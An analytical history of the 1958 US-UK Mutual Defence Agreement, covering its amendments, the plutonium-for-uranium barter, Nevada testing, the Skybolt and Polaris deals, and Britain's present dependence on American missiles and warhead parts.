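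The United States sometimes gives consent, as it has under AUKUS, its partnership with Australia and Britain. Britain is to supply reactors for Australian submarines whose design includes American technology. Commodore Paul Carter of the British Ministry of Defence told a House of Lords committee that Britain could not take part without the 1958 agreement, because it needs the American technology (International Agreements Committee, *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement*, 2024). A separate agreement among the three countries covers submarine propulsion but not weapons. Australia will receive each reactor as a complete power module, with no access to the fuel inside, so it can use the technology without getting everything that Britain gets.

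### Weapon parts and nuclear material

The original agreement covered information and a submarine reactor, but a country with a weapon design still needs parts and nuclear material to build the weapon. The May 1959 amendment, which took effect on 20 July, added Article III *bis*, which allowed the transfer of both.

Under this article, the United States transfers non-nuclear parts of atomic weapons to Britain to improve its training and "operational readiness". It also transfers special nuclear material for military reactors and weapons. Before transferring material for weapons, the United States must determine that Britain needs it to improve its ability to design or make weapons. The same test applies to weapon designs. Britain supplies nuclear material and equipment in return. The governments agree quantities, timing and terms case by case, so the article does not commit the United States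 to a particular amount.

The ban on transferring complete weapons stayed in place. The United States could send Britain a design, the non-nuclear parts and the plutonium or uranium, but Britain had to produce the finished weapon. Between 2020 and 2023 the United States sent Britain 955 non-nuclear parts, according to figures from the research group Nuclear Information Service, cited in Salisbury CND's *Briefing on US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (2024).

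Other allies signed similarly worded agreements that permit much less. The equivalent article in the text published by the Government of Canada rules out transfers of complete weapons and non-nuclear weapon parts. Italy's agreement, also in the United Nations Treaty Series, rules out special nuclear material too, though Italy could still receive some non-nuclear parts of wider weapons systems for training. Much of the remaining wording matches the British agreement, so these differences came from a few changed words in a standard form.

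The British agreement is still the broadest of its kind that the United States has with any country, according to the US Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024). Joe Pitt-Rashid, the Ministry of Defence's director of strategy and policy for nuclear matters, told the Lords committee much the same. He said he believed France had some high-level dialogue with the United States, but nothing as deep.

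### The first exchanges

The two sides began exchanging designs almost as soon as they legally could. In meetings in August and September 1958, the Americans disclosed nine weapon designs and the British seven. The quality of the British work surprised the Americans, and John Corner thought British scientists had gained about two years from the meetings.

The exchange of nine designs for seven was probably uneven, because the United States had five more years' experience of testing hydrogen bombs and a far larger stockpile. Corner's estimate of how long the British would have needed to learn the same things alone is also only one participant's judgment. Still, the British could understand what they saw and had something to offer in return, which was roughly the assumption behind the substantial progress test.

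### How the joint working groups operate

Article VI provides only that information will pass through "channels existing or hereafter agreed". A few meetings between senior scientists could not support two weapons programmes for decades, so the main channels became the joint working groups, which are standing groups of British and American specialists, each covering one technical subject. The governments had set up at least fifteen by 1959.

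In *Mutual Defence Agreement*, a written answer published in Hansard in the mid-1990s, the British defence minister James Arbuthnot called the joint working groups "the focal points for technical exchanges" and listed their seventeen subjects. These include warhead physics and nuclear materials, as well as related work such as manufacturing practices, buildings, computing, accident response and counter-terrorism. Separate groups cover missiles, because Britain buys them under a different agreement.

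A few years later another minister, Lewis Moonie, listed sixteen groups in Hansard's *Joint Working Groups*. Test monitoring had gone from the list, and both countries had by then stopped testing. The groups' official numbers ran from 6 to 43 with many gaps, which suggests that the governments open and close groups as the work changes. Moonie also gave the number of meetings connected with the groups:

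| Year | Meetings in Britain | Meetings in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 (from May) | 64 | 79 |
| 1998 | 78 | 148 |
| 1999 | 78 | 123 |
| 2000 | 66 | 116 |
| 2001 | 61 | 120 |

Between three and five meetings take place under the agreement in an average week, well over half of them in the United States. In October 2000, the group on warhead physics met at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, the British weapons laboratory at Aldermaston. Staff came from all three American weapons laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

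Contact on this scale continued. British staff made about 2,000 visits to American nuclear sites from 2007 to 2009, although counts of visits and meetings are not directly comparable.

The supplier still has the right to refuse a request for information, and General Groves had found room in the wartime rules to hold information back. But in the joint working groups, the people asking for information regularly meet the people who hold it, and they know each other's work. This probably makes a refusal harder to justify and a useful request easier to frame.

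The Americans also benefit from this. Pitt-Rashid told the Lords committee that very few people are qualified to work on these programmes, so a second scientific community that can look at a problem afresh is valuable. He thought the Americans got "huge value" from British expertise, but acknowledged that on balance Britain gained more. Outsiders can do little to check either claim. In the same written answer, Arbuthnot withheld details of what the missile groups did. Ministers have also avoided most written questions about the agreement on grounds of national security, according to *What's behind the deepening US-UK nuclear weapon cooperation?* by BASIC, a think tank that works on nuclear disarmament.

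### Duration and the end of the expiry date

Under Article XII, the agreement lasts until both governments agree to end it, but either government alone can stop the exchange of information under Article II by giving a year's notice. In the 1958 text, that notice could take effect only after ten years, and after that only at five-year intervals.

It is unclear whether the intervals still apply. An unofficial compilation of the current text, the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2024), does not include them. But *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact* (Kuramitsu, 2024) quotes the Nuclear Information Service as saying that a government can end information sharing only "at certain times".

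Article III *bis* originally permitted transfers of parts and material only until 31 December 1969, but the governments repeatedly extended the deadline. In Hansard (1995) a Foreign Office minister listed six amendments that took effect between 1969 and 1994, and said that the main purpose of each was to extend this article. In June 2004 President George W. Bush sent Congress a further amendment extending the transfers to the end of 2014, which the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, has reproduced. Another amendment extended them to the end of 2024.

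The latest amendment, signed on 25 July 2024, removed the expiry date for shipments under Article III *bis*. It took effect on 14 November, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024). Most of the treaty was already permanent, though people often describe the amendment as making it so. If the governments had let the date pass, the shipments would have lost their legal basis while the rest of the agreement continued.

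Claire Mills, in a House of Commons Library briefing quoted in the UK Defence Journal's *Britain proposes removing expiry date from UK-US nuke pact* (2024), described many of the other changes as "minor technical amendments" to outdated language and definitions, but a few are more substantial. The UK government's command paper, *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024), makes the terms on naval reactors reciprocal, so Britain could in future supply the United States, though Pitt-Rashid said there was no current plan to do so. It also removes Britain's promise to cover American liability for reactors. Instead, each government waives most claims over what it receives. The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* drew Parliament's attention to this change, among others.

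In 1958 the third-party consent rule covered only classified information, but it now applies to any information that one government supplies under the agreement, including sensitive unclassified material. The rule would now also outlast the agreement, so if the two governments ended their cooperation, Britain would still need American permission to share what it had already received.

The agreement gives Britain a permanent legal route to American help without guaranteeing any particular help. The United States can refuse a design or a shipment without giving notice or ending the agreement. It can decide that sharing would be too great a risk, or not agree terms. Cooperation must also comply with each country's laws, so Congress could restrict it again, as it did in 1946.

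The expiry date had brought the agreement back to Parliament every ten years. The UK Parliament motion *Mutual Defence Agreement* (2024), tabled in September 2024 and eventually signed by 27 MPs, noted the loss of this regular review. Members of the Lords committee were unhappy too. Pitt-Rashid had called many of the amendments "housekeeping", but withdrew the word when Lord Boateng questioned him. He also conceded that keeping the review would have been no great disadvantage, although he did not expect the United States to react well if Britain tried to reopen the point. Any future amendment that needs ratification will still go to Parliament, but neither government now has to propose one.

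### The dispute over the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Opponents also used renewals to challenge the agreement's legality. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, requires Britain and the United States to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament. In 2004 two British lawyers, Rabinder Singh and Christine Chinkin, advised disarmament groups that it was "strongly arguable" that renewing the agreement would breach the treaty. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament's briefing *US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (2018) relies on their opinion.

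Singh and Chinkin argued that two countries with a duty to work towards disarmament should not extend an agreement to improve each other's nuclear weapons. They were more cautious about whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty had overridden the 1958 agreement. When the same countries sign two treaties on the same subject, the later one normally prevails where they conflict. In the opinion, as published by the Acronym Institute, they wrote that it was unclear whether these two treaties counted as being on the same subject, because lawyers interpret that phrase strictly. This made renewal easier to challenge than the original agreement, since each extension was a new decision by governments already bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

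The British government rejects the argument. In 2024 the Ministry of Defence said that cooperation was consistent with the treaty because the 1958 agreement does not provide for the transfer of nuclear weapons or of control over them. Pitt-Rashid gave the Lords committee the same answer and added that Britain remained committed to negotiating in good faith towards disarmament. When Lord German asked what Britain had done about this in the previous ten years, Pitt-Rashid described a worsening international situation and offered to write to the committee with details.

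The point about transfers is a good answer to a charge under Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids nuclear-armed states to hand over nuclear weapons, as the 1958 agreement also does. But Singh and Chinkin relied on Article VI, which concerns disarmament, and there the government has offered little beyond a statement of its commitment. Still, it is hard to show that any one agreement breaches Article VI, because the article sets no deadline and does not expressly forbid a nuclear-armed state to maintain or improve its weapons while it negotiates. "Strongly arguable" is also a lawyer's judgment that a case is worth making, which is weaker than a prediction that a court would accept it. Now that the agreement has no expiry date, opponents no longer have a scheduled renewal to challenge.

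## The materials, reactors and warheads that changed hands

The United States usually received something in return for what it sent Britain. The table lists the main exchanges. Its last row covers American weapons based in Britain, which came under separate arrangements.

| | What Britain received | What the United States received |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | One complete S5W reactor, its fuel, and the technology to build more | Payment, and information on submarine design and on making submarines quieter |
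| Warheads | American designs, one of which Britain adapted as Red Snow | British designs and ideas, notably in electronics and high explosives |
| Nuclear material, 1960–1979 | 6.7 kg of tritium and 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium | About 5.37 tonnes of plutonium |
| Testing | Use of the Nevada Test Site for 24 tests, 1962–1991 | Data from the British tests, and use of Christmas Island for its own |
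| Weapons based in Britain | Wartime access to American bombs and warheads, and sixty Thor missiles | Missile bases within range of the Soviet Union |

### One reactor and its successors

By October 1957, Rear Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's nuclear submarine programme, thought that questions from Royal Navy officers were slowing work on Polaris, the new American submarine-launched missile. He feared that any delay would turn Congress towards land-based missiles. The British officers, who were studying his programme on Eisenhower's instructions, complained that the answers came slowly. Rickover therefore proposed that Westinghouse, an American reactor manufacturer, sell Britain a complete reactor so that the Royal Navy could get on with building its own submarine. The British government endorsed the idea.

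Britain bought one reactor, an S5W, the type that powered the US Navy's Skipjack-class submarines. It installed the reactor in HMS Dreadnought, its first nuclear-powered submarine, which entered service in 1963. Westinghouse also passed the technology to Rolls-Royce, which based its own PWR1 reactor on it. The Royal Navy used the PWR1 in five later classes of submarine.

In return, Britain gave the Americans a good deal of information about designing submarines and making them quieter. Neither government seems to have put a price on it, so its value is hard to compare with the reactor's.

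The S5W ran on uranium enriched to 93 to 97 per cent. Much of the highly enriched uranium that Britain got from the United States went into submarine fuel, not weapons. Britain stopped making its own for military purposes in March 1963. After that it imported uranium, processed it in Lancashire and shipped it to Ohio for enrichment, and the Royal Air Force flew the enriched uranium home. By March 2002 Britain had 21.86 tonnes, enough to fuel its submarines for about eighty years.

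### Red Snow

Before each round of talks, Eisenhower had to approve what American officials could disclose. They asked him on 19 August 1958, he agreed two days later, and the first meeting began on 27 August. Vance (1958), in *Letter From Acting AEC Chairman to Eisenhower*, reported that some of the British information generally paralleled what the Americans had provided. He wrote that the British then "went further" and described the general state of their weapons programme and what they still needed to develop. The British had reason to be open, because access to American designs depended on what Britain needed.

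The American design most useful to Britain was probably the Mark 28 hydrogen bomb. It was lighter than Green Grass, the British warhead then in use, and needed much less plutonium and uranium. British engineers adapted it to meet their own safety rules and named the result Red Snow. Britain used it in the Blue Steel missile and in a new version of Yellow Sun, the main British hydrogen bomb.

According to the historian Richard Moore, a Yellow Sun bomb cost £1,200,000 with Green Grass and £500,000 with Red Snow. Britain therefore saved £700,000 on each bomb, or 58 per cent, and could buy 24 bombs for £12 million instead of ten.

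This probably overstates the value of American help. By September 1958 Britain was testing newer designs of its own, and it might eventually have replaced Green Grass with something cheaper. But Red Snow spared it much of the expense and delay of developing a replacement.

The Americans also gained from these early meetings. They were especially interested in the British design Halliard 1, and William Cook, a leader of the British weapons programme, changed the test series then under way to include it instead of a lighter version. The US Atomic Energy Commission told the Joint Committee that some British advances appeared likely to benefit the United States.

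### The plutonium barter

Britain traded plutonium for American uranium and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in weapons. In early 1959 John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, explained the proposed trade to Eisenhower. According to a note of the meeting by Goodpaster, the president's staff secretary, Britain wanted enriched uranium for ten to twelve years so that it would not have to build an enrichment plant to produce it. The United States wanted plutonium because it was moving towards smaller weapons, which used more of it.

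The Americans were offering one gram of uranium for each gram of plutonium, and the British were asking for two and a half. McCone thought they could settle at two.

For decades British ministers kept the quantities secret. In 1984 Margaret Thatcher would not even say what share of the plutonium had come from civil power stations, because that might help someone calculate the total and so work out how much enriched uranium Britain had received (Hansard (1984)). The US Department of Energy released the figures in 1997 with British support, and the Ministry of Defence repeated them in *Plutonium and Aldermaston* (2000). Britain sent the plutonium in three batches:

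| Batch | Years | Plutonium sent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barter A | 1960–1969 | 0.5 tonnes | Military reactors |
| Barter B | 1964–1969 | 4.1 tonnes | Military reactors and civil power stations |
| Barter C | 1975–1979 | 0.8 tonnes | Military reactors |

The 5.37 tonnes that Britain eventually sent come to 5.37 million grams. At the price the Joint Committee had objected to in 1958, and then at Britain's production cost, they would be worth:

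- about $161 million at $30 a gram
- about $64 million at $12 a gram

These sums only illustrate the scale of the trade, because the governments settled on a barter and the United States paid neither. When an MP asked in the early 1980s how much plutonium Britain had sold to the United States since 1971, the minister replied that Britain had sold none but had exchanged some for other materials (Hansard's *Plutonium*).

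In the mid-1950s the Atomic Energy Commission set a price of about $16 a gram for enriched uranium sold for civil reactors abroad. At that price, the 7.5 tonnes Britain received would be worth at most $120 million, or about $22 for every gram of plutonium it sent, and Britain received the tritium as well. This estimate is rough because it applies a 1950s price to a trade that lasted until 1979, but it suggests that Britain got back well over its cost of producing the plutonium. On the same basis, McCone's two-to-one rate would have valued plutonium at $32 a gram, slightly more than the price the Joint Committee had found too high.

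The plutonium was also a smaller sacrifice for Britain than the quantity suggests. Britain sent the United States more plutonium than it held in its own defence stockpile in March 1999, which was 3.51 tonnes. But some of what it sent was reactor-grade, a by-product of generating electricity, and the Ministry of Defence says it never needed that grade for weapons. The trade suited both countries because each could spare its material more easily than the other could make it.

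The American use of the plutonium later became a sensitive subject in Britain. The United States used some of the early deliveries for military purposes. In 1964 it promised not to use plutonium from British civil reactors in weapons, and the civil plutonium went to reactor research and to making californium, another radioactive element. Some of the Barter C plutonium, which came entirely from military reactors, went into American weapons.

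The Ministry of Defence accepts that nobody can trace individual atoms, because the same plant reprocessed civil and military fuel together. Britain and the United States separated civil and military material in their records, as a bank tracks each customer's money without setting aside particular notes. The two countries also sent each other 0.47 tonnes of plutonium outside the barter, and the details were still classified when the ministry published its account.

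### Testing in Nevada

In 1951 Britain asked to test its first atomic bomb in Nevada. Truman approved a counter-offer under which Americans would run the test and only selected British scientists could take part. Britain would have had to share its results without seeing any American data. Cherwell also pointed out that if the bomb failed to go off in front of the Americans, "we should look very foolish indeed", and Britain tested it in Australia instead.

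The terms for testing British warheads in Nevada were much better in 1961 than they had been ten years earlier. The 1958 agreement does not mention such tests, but it gave the two governments a legal framework for them. In November 1961 Macmillan asked President John F. Kennedy for permission to test a warhead there. The warhead was intended for Skybolt, the American missile that Eisenhower had promised Britain, and weapon designers in both countries wanted to see the result. The first test took place on 1 March 1962.

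For each test, the head of the British weapons laboratory at Aldermaston sent a request to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. The president and the National Security Council then both had to approve it. Britain supplied the device and the instruments to measure the explosion. The United States supplied nearly everything else, including the cables and recording equipment, and received the data in return. A joint working group coordinated the work.

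Not all the tests went well. The first test used a warhead based on an American design, but with a safer and weaker British explosive, and the blast was too small for its purpose. Another failed in September 1964 because of a fault in an American-made part. Britain repeated it successfully a year later, and the improved design saved 166 kg of plutonium and £2.5 million across the warheads for Britain's Polaris missiles, which was a lot for a country with a small stockpile.

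In return, Britain provided data and, in 1962, let the United States carry out atmospheric tests at Christmas Island, the site of Grapple X.

British testing also helped to keep American information coming. According to a defence minute from about 1987, transcribed by Stewart (2024) in *UK Nuclear Defence Policy and Weapons Plan 1987*, the United States withdrew its help on everything except basic technology when Britain stopped testing between 1963 and 1971. Those dates are slightly wrong, since Britain tested in Nevada in 1964 and 1965 and then not until 1974. Frank Panton, a former British nuclear intelligence official, remembered new American approvals drying up from 1965 until 1971 or 1972, which fits the test record better. The American withdrawal does not seem to be in doubt. According to the minute, exchanges on design recovered and then grew after Britain started testing again.

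The pause shows how the substantial progress test could still matter after Britain had passed it. Britain remained legally qualified throughout, but American officials were much less interested in sharing designs with a partner that was no longer producing results of its own.

### American weapons on British bases

Britain also had American nuclear weapons on its airfields, under an arrangement called Project E, but they never belonged to Britain. The arrangement grew out of Churchill's talks with Eisenhower in Bermuda in 1953, and the two governments settled the terms in 1957, a year before the Mutual Defence Agreement. Britain wanted the weapons because it was building bombers much faster than it could build bombs for them.

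American personnel kept the bombs in secure stores on the same bases as the British aircraft and did all the maintenance. The Royal Air Force could use the bombs only if the US president released them. The bomb doors on some British Canberra bombers opened slightly too narrowly for the American bomb's tail fins, so engineers cut half an inch off each fin.

Project E gave Britain more firepower but took away some of its independence, since the US president could refuse to release the weapons. Partly for that reason, the Royal Air Force stopped using them in its main long-range bombers in 1962, when it had enough powerful British bombs. Other British units kept American weapons, the last of which left service in 1992.

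A similar arrangement covered the sixty Thor missiles. The Royal Air Force operated them from 1959 to 1963, while the United States kept custody of the warheads. The United States gained its launch sites, and Britain gained missiles without having to develop them.

McCone told Eisenhower in 1959 of some British talk of obtaining American weapons outright. He advised against it because it would have required changing the law again and caused problems with the French and the Italians.

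### Who gained more

Most of the evidence suggests that Britain gained more from the exchanges. Lorna Arnold, the official historian of the British hydrogen bomb, thought they were bound to favour Britain but "were not entirely one-sided". In her judgment the British were equal to the Americans, or perhaps ahead, in electronics and high explosives, and had useful ideas in many other areas. She drew on the records of the British programme, so she could judge what British scientists learned better than what the Americans did with British ideas.

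The US State Department's *US-UK Relationship Enters a New Era*, an intelligence assessment from 1985, says that the United States "benefits greatly" from its relationship with Britain, but in the same sentence calls the relationship "clearly more vital for Britain". This assessment covers the whole relationship, including diplomacy, so it is limited evidence of American gains from the 1958 agreement in particular.

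Critics doubt that the exchange benefits either country. In *US-UK nuclear weapons collaboration under the Mutual Defence Agreement*, a report for BASIC, Chamberlain, Butler and Andrews (2004) rejected the claim that it was mutually beneficial. They thought nuclear deterrence was "at best an expensive irrelevance" to the dangers Britain faced after the Cold War. If they are right, Britain gains nothing from a cheaper warhead. But their argument is about whether Britain should have nuclear weapons, and it does not settle which country gained more from the trade.

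The same report's figures on visits show how hard the balance is to measure, since they don't establish which side learned more. In 2002 staff from Aldermaston made 182 visits to the United States, and American officials made 103 visits to Aldermaston. But more people travelled to Aldermaston, with 485 Americans visiting and 313 Aldermaston staff going the other way.

The clearest American gain was the use of British territory, though this did not depend on the 1958 agreement. RAND, an American research organisation, said the nuclear relationship "works both ways" because the United States depended on Britain as a base for both conventional and nuclear forces. American spending on laboratories could not have replaced airfields so near the Soviet Union. But American bombers had used British airfields for years before the agreement, and Britain had its own reasons to provide them because it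 wanted American protection.

The United States needed almost nothing that Britain supplied under the agreement. It had its own plutonium reactors and test programme, and far more weapons scientists. British contributions saved it some time and money, and sometimes gave it a better idea. Britain saved much more relative to the size of its programme, and got a submarine reactor and a light, cheap warhead years earlier than it could have alone.

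British officials understood this well. In the minute that Stewart transcribed, an air commodore addressed how easily the United States could abandon its nuclear obligations to Britain. He noted that Britain had recently lent the Americans some tritium, but only a tiny fraction of what they needed. British technical help over the years had also been useful to them, he wrote, but "no single issue could have been used as a bargaining counter".

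## What Britain's dependence on American supply has meant

In 1958 Britain made its own bombs, enriched its own uranium and was developing its own long-range missile. If American help had stopped that year, Britain would still have had nuclear weapons, though heavier and more expensive ones. By the end of the 1960s its main nuclear force consisted of British submarines carrying American missiles, and Britain had no missile programme of its own to fall back on. This dependence grew gradually, as ministers gave up one part of the national programme after another because the Americans offered something cheaper or better.

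### The end of Blue Streak

Britain began work on the Blue Streak missile in 1953. It used liquid fuel, and by 1958 officials feared that the Soviet Union could destroy it before launch. The Americans were developing an alternative called Skybolt, which a bomber would release in flight. With Skybolt, Britain could keep using the bombers it had already paid for. In March 1960 Eisenhower agreed to sell it to Macmillan for the cost of making each missile, with the United States paying all the development costs. On 13 April the British government announced that it was cancelling Blue Streak.

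British officials had also considered the submarine-launched Polaris, but they thought it unproven, expensive and unlikely to be ready for British use before the early 1970s, so Skybolt seemed the better bargain. The United States promised Britain at least 100 Skybolt missiles, according to TIME's *Foreign Relations Beyond Skybolt*, and the British built many of their defence plans around them.

Britain stopped enriching uranium for military use in 1963. The dependence this created was milder than its dependence on American missiles, because uranium keeps and Britain could stockpile it. Missiles need regular overhaul, so a large stock of them isn't enough to protect a country against a cut-off.

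### The Skybolt crisis

Late in 1962 the Kennedy administration decided to cancel the Skybolt missile. Kennedy and Macmillan met at Nassau in the Bahamas from 18 to 21 December. According to their *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan* (The American Presidency Project), the United States was cancelling Skybolt because Kennedy no longer expected it to meet its original cost estimate or timetable, and because the United States had other weapons that could do the job.

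Many people in Britain suspected another motive. The Spectator's *Danger* (1962) cited a hint in an American technical journal that Washington wanted to see the end of the independent British deterrent. It criticised Kennedy's diplomacy as clumsy and dangerous if that was the aim, and the handling of the announcement as inexcusably tactless if the aim was only to save money. The suspicion had some basis, since Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, had publicly criticised small national nuclear forces that June.

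Cost is still the likelier explanation. At Nassau, Kennedy offered to continue developing Skybolt jointly, with each country paying half of the remaining cost. He probably would not have done so if he wanted to disarm Britain, although a skeptic could reply that he expected the missile to fail. Macmillan declined because it was unclear whether Skybolt would work, when it would be ready and what it would finally cost. Kennedy then suggested Hound Dog, another American air-launched missile, which Macmillan rejected on technical grounds.

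The American motive made little practical difference to Britain's position. In 1960 Britain had been offered the missile free of development costs. Now it would have to pay half of an unknown sum, because the United States had decided that it did not need the missile. Britain had no say in that decision and had already cancelled the alternative.

### What Britain got at Nassau

Macmillan wanted Polaris, and Kennedy agreed to supply the missiles "on a continuing basis", without warheads. Britain would build the submarines and the warheads, and would assign the submarines to NATO in return. Both governments would also do their best to create a multilateral NATO nuclear force, to which the United States would contribute at least as much as Britain. France refused a similar offer from Kennedy.

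Kennedy and Macmillan disagreed about how far this should limit British control. According to Dale, Kennedy said that the multilateral project must not become "a mere cover for national deterrents". They also discussed what Macmillan should tell Parliament. Macmillan did not want to define a precise text and preferred to say only that he had assigned the British force to NATO.

Their statement largely settled the matter in Britain's favour through an exception. British forces would serve the defence of the Western alliance in all circumstances, except where the British government "may decide that supreme national interests are at stake". The statement does not define those interests or give the United States any part in judging them, so Britain had a freedom it did not have with the Project E bombs. A British government would be unlikely to consider firing nuclear weapons over anything less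 than supreme national interests, so the exception covers nearly every case in which control would matter.

The multilateral force was never created. British negotiators kept it out of the main text of the sales agreement that followed, though that text refers to the Nassau terms. An official letter of the same date, printed in Hansard (1963), restated the promise to work towards the force.

### The Polaris Sales Agreement

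The two governments signed the *Polaris Sales Agreement* on 6 April 1963. It covers missiles without warheads, the equipment to launch and aim them, navigation systems, spare parts, training and the use of American test ranges. Britain pays what the US Navy pays, plus 5 per cent towards research and development.

The 5 per cent surcharge was a compromise. American officials expected the development costs of the latest Polaris model to exceed $700 million by 1968, and had wanted Britain to share them. Macmillan refused an open-ended commitment and proposed the surcharge instead. He told his ambassador to warn Kennedy that the British government would probably fall if the Nassau deal collapsed. Kennedy remarked that the proposal "was not the most generous offer he had ever heard of" but accepted it.

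The agreement tied the British programme to the American one. American factories made Britain's Polaris missiles on the same production lines as the US Navy's, to the same standards and on a schedule that suited those lines. A joint group of officials met roughly every three months, and each government was to share later modifications with the other. Britain received the technical documents it needed to operate the system and, case by case, to make items for maintenance, repair and modification. This allowed Britain to keep the system working but did not give it a missile industry.

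The Americans also limited what they shared, and the US Navy gave one British mission a list of subjects it would not discuss, including the devices that help a warhead get past missile defences. The new missile increased Britain's need for help under the 1958 agreement, because British scientists knew nothing about the American warhead for the latest Polaris. They could see the details in January 1963 only after the president had authorised disclosure.

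Polaris was a successful purchase. Britain built its four submarines on time and within budget, and the first went on patrol in June 1968. They were much harder for the Soviet Union to find than bombers on an airfield. After losing Skybolt, the missile it had been promised, Britain got a better one, largely because the American president did not want to bring down a friendly government. The Skybolt deal had not obliged him to find a replacement.

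### Trident and the halt to testing

In 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government chose to replace Polaris with another American missile, the model of Trident then entering American service. In 1982, after the United States decided to move to the larger Trident II, Britain changed its order so that it would not have to maintain an older missile alone. The two governments extended the 1963 agreement to Trident II through an exchange of notes (UK Parliament, *Exchange of Notes*, 1983) rather than a new treaty, and replaced the 5 per cent surcharge on development with a payment of $116 million. The first British Trident submarine, HMS Vanguard, entered service in December 1994.

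Britain lost its nuclear test site in the autumn of 1992, when Congress passed and President George H. W. Bush signed a law that halted American tests for nine months and restricted them after that. President Bill Clinton extended the halt the following year. Britain had carried out all its tests in Nevada for three decades and had no other site. Its last test was in November 1991, and it was preparing another when the halt began.

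Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992 because the United States did. Macmillan had been able to bargain with Kennedy over Skybolt, but the decision to stop testing came from Congress, and the United States had no substitute to offer. Britain later joined the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, so its own commitment now rules out testing too.

### Who can fire the missiles

British politicians of most parties speak of an "independent nuclear deterrent". The phrase may mean that Britain can fire its missiles without permission, that it could keep them working for years without American help, or that it could design their successors alone. The evidence for these three claims differs considerably.

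The Economist's *British nukes are utterly reliant on America* (2026) and Chatham House's *The UK’s nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025) together give a fairly full picture of who provides what:

| Part of the force | Provider |
|---|---|
| Decision to fire | The British prime minister |
| Submarines | Britain |
| Missiles and their overhaul | The United States |
| Aeroshells, which protect warheads as they re-enter the atmosphere | The United States |
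| Warhead design | Britain, drawing on American designs |
| Non-nuclear warhead parts | Mostly the United States |
| Tritium | The United States |

The power to fire is the best supported of the three. A naval officer familiar with the system told The Economist that Britain can fire its missiles "completely independently" and that they don't rely on America's GPS satellites. UK Defence Journal's *What is Operational Independence* argues that Britain alone decides when, where and how to use them. Outsiders have to take some of this on trust because the details of the system are secret.

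Critics rarely dispute directly that a prime minister can immediately fire the missiles aboard a submarine. Norman Dombey, in *Britain's Nuclear Subservience*, argues that British nuclear capability depends on the United States, starting with the evidence of the rented missiles and the warhead. The Liberal Democrats' *Britain's nuclear deterrent depends on Trump. It's time to change that* says the deterrent is "not truly independent", again because of leasing and maintenance. Both claims are compatible with the prime minister's ability to fire the missiles.

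It is harder to tell whether an enemy believes that Britain would fire without American approval. In *Don't abandon the US-UK nuclear relationship* (Defense One, June 2026), Jamie Kwong, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, acknowledges some doubt about whether Russia believes it, but thinks that Russia still seems to treat the British force as credible.

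### How long the force would last alone

Britain is much weaker on missiles. American staff store and overhaul the Trident missiles at Kings Bay in Georgia, and each missile has to return there every few years. The Economist estimates that if the United States ended all cooperation, Britain could keep one submarine's worth of missiles at sea and another in reserve, which might last a few years.

Sources disagree about whether Britain owns the missiles. Chatham House describes them as purchased, while the Conservative politician Tom Tugendhat, in The Reset's *Nuclear powered sovereignty*, describes them as leased from a shared pool. Britain paid for missiles, but it draws them from a common stock and returns them to it. In a dispute, the number of missiles Britain physically held would matter more than who legally owned them.

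The warheads also depend on American supply. An insider told The Economist that the United States makes virtually all the non-fissile components. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control specialist, believes Britain cannot make certain materials that go between the two stages of a hydrogen bomb. Tritium decays, so warheads need fresh supplies of it.

UK Defence Journal accepts that Britain relies on American support but calls the arrangements resilient, because the two governments designed them to survive political turbulence. It also says that Britain could in theory reproduce the American facilities. The cost would be enormous. Dominic Cummings, a former adviser to the prime minister, has put it at more than £100 billion, though this is one person's estimate, with no published breakdown.

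Both camps accept that a cut-off would be serious and disagree about how likely it is. The treaties make an orderly end to cooperation slow, but as Chatham House points out, the United States could ignore them or threaten to do so as leverage. It could also delay a shipment.

### Designing the next warhead

Britain's current warhead, Holbrook, derives from the American W76, and Britain is developing a replacement, Astraea. *UK confirms new Astraea nuclear warhead progressing* (Lisa West, 2025) reports that the Ministry of Defence confirmed in October 2025 that the project was progressing, and calls the warhead "sovereign". Astraea also has close links to the W93, a new American warhead, and both countries' warheads have to fit the same aeroshell. In 2020, British ministers were worried enough about the W93 that the defence secretary, Ben Wallace, wrote to members of Congress urging them to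 fund it.

Experts disagree about what British scientists could do alone. As far as Lewis knows, Britain has never designed a modern thermonuclear weapon by itself; the Americans produce a design and the British modify it. A British official told The Economist that the country could manage if it had to, and said of the Americans, "We've got what we need out of them on Astraea." Both could be right, because British scientists may already have the information they need to finish the Astraea warhead and still struggle with the next one.

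British hydrogen bombs impressed the Americans in 1958, but the British designers could test their ideas. The last people with experience of British tests are now retired or close to retirement.

A government review in 2013 found that Britain would need 17 years to field a new Trident warhead and 24 years to field one for a cruise missile. Critics thought a crash programme would be faster, but even one that halved the time would take more than eight years to produce a Trident warhead, probably longer than the existing missiles would last without American overhaul. Britain could therefore run out of usable missiles before the new warhead was ready, and it would need to build a new missile too.

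### Did dependence save money?

Kwong argues that without American help, Britain would have had to pay much more to remain a nuclear power, perhaps more than it could sustain. The early evidence supports her. Britain paid a 5 per cent surcharge on Polaris when it might have had to pay a share of $700 million in development costs, and running the submarines took only about 2 per cent of its defence budget. Chatham House puts Trident's share of the budget at about 6 per cent in 2023, which may still be less than a separate British missile would have cost.

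France is the obvious comparison, because it built its own missiles and warheads. The New Statesman (2026) argues that France kept more control of its weapons than Britain did, and at a lower cost, partly because French leaders gave the programme steady attention. If that is right, independence need not cost more over the long run. But the two countries define their nuclear budgets differently, and the difference in results may be due more to British management than to reliance on American supply.

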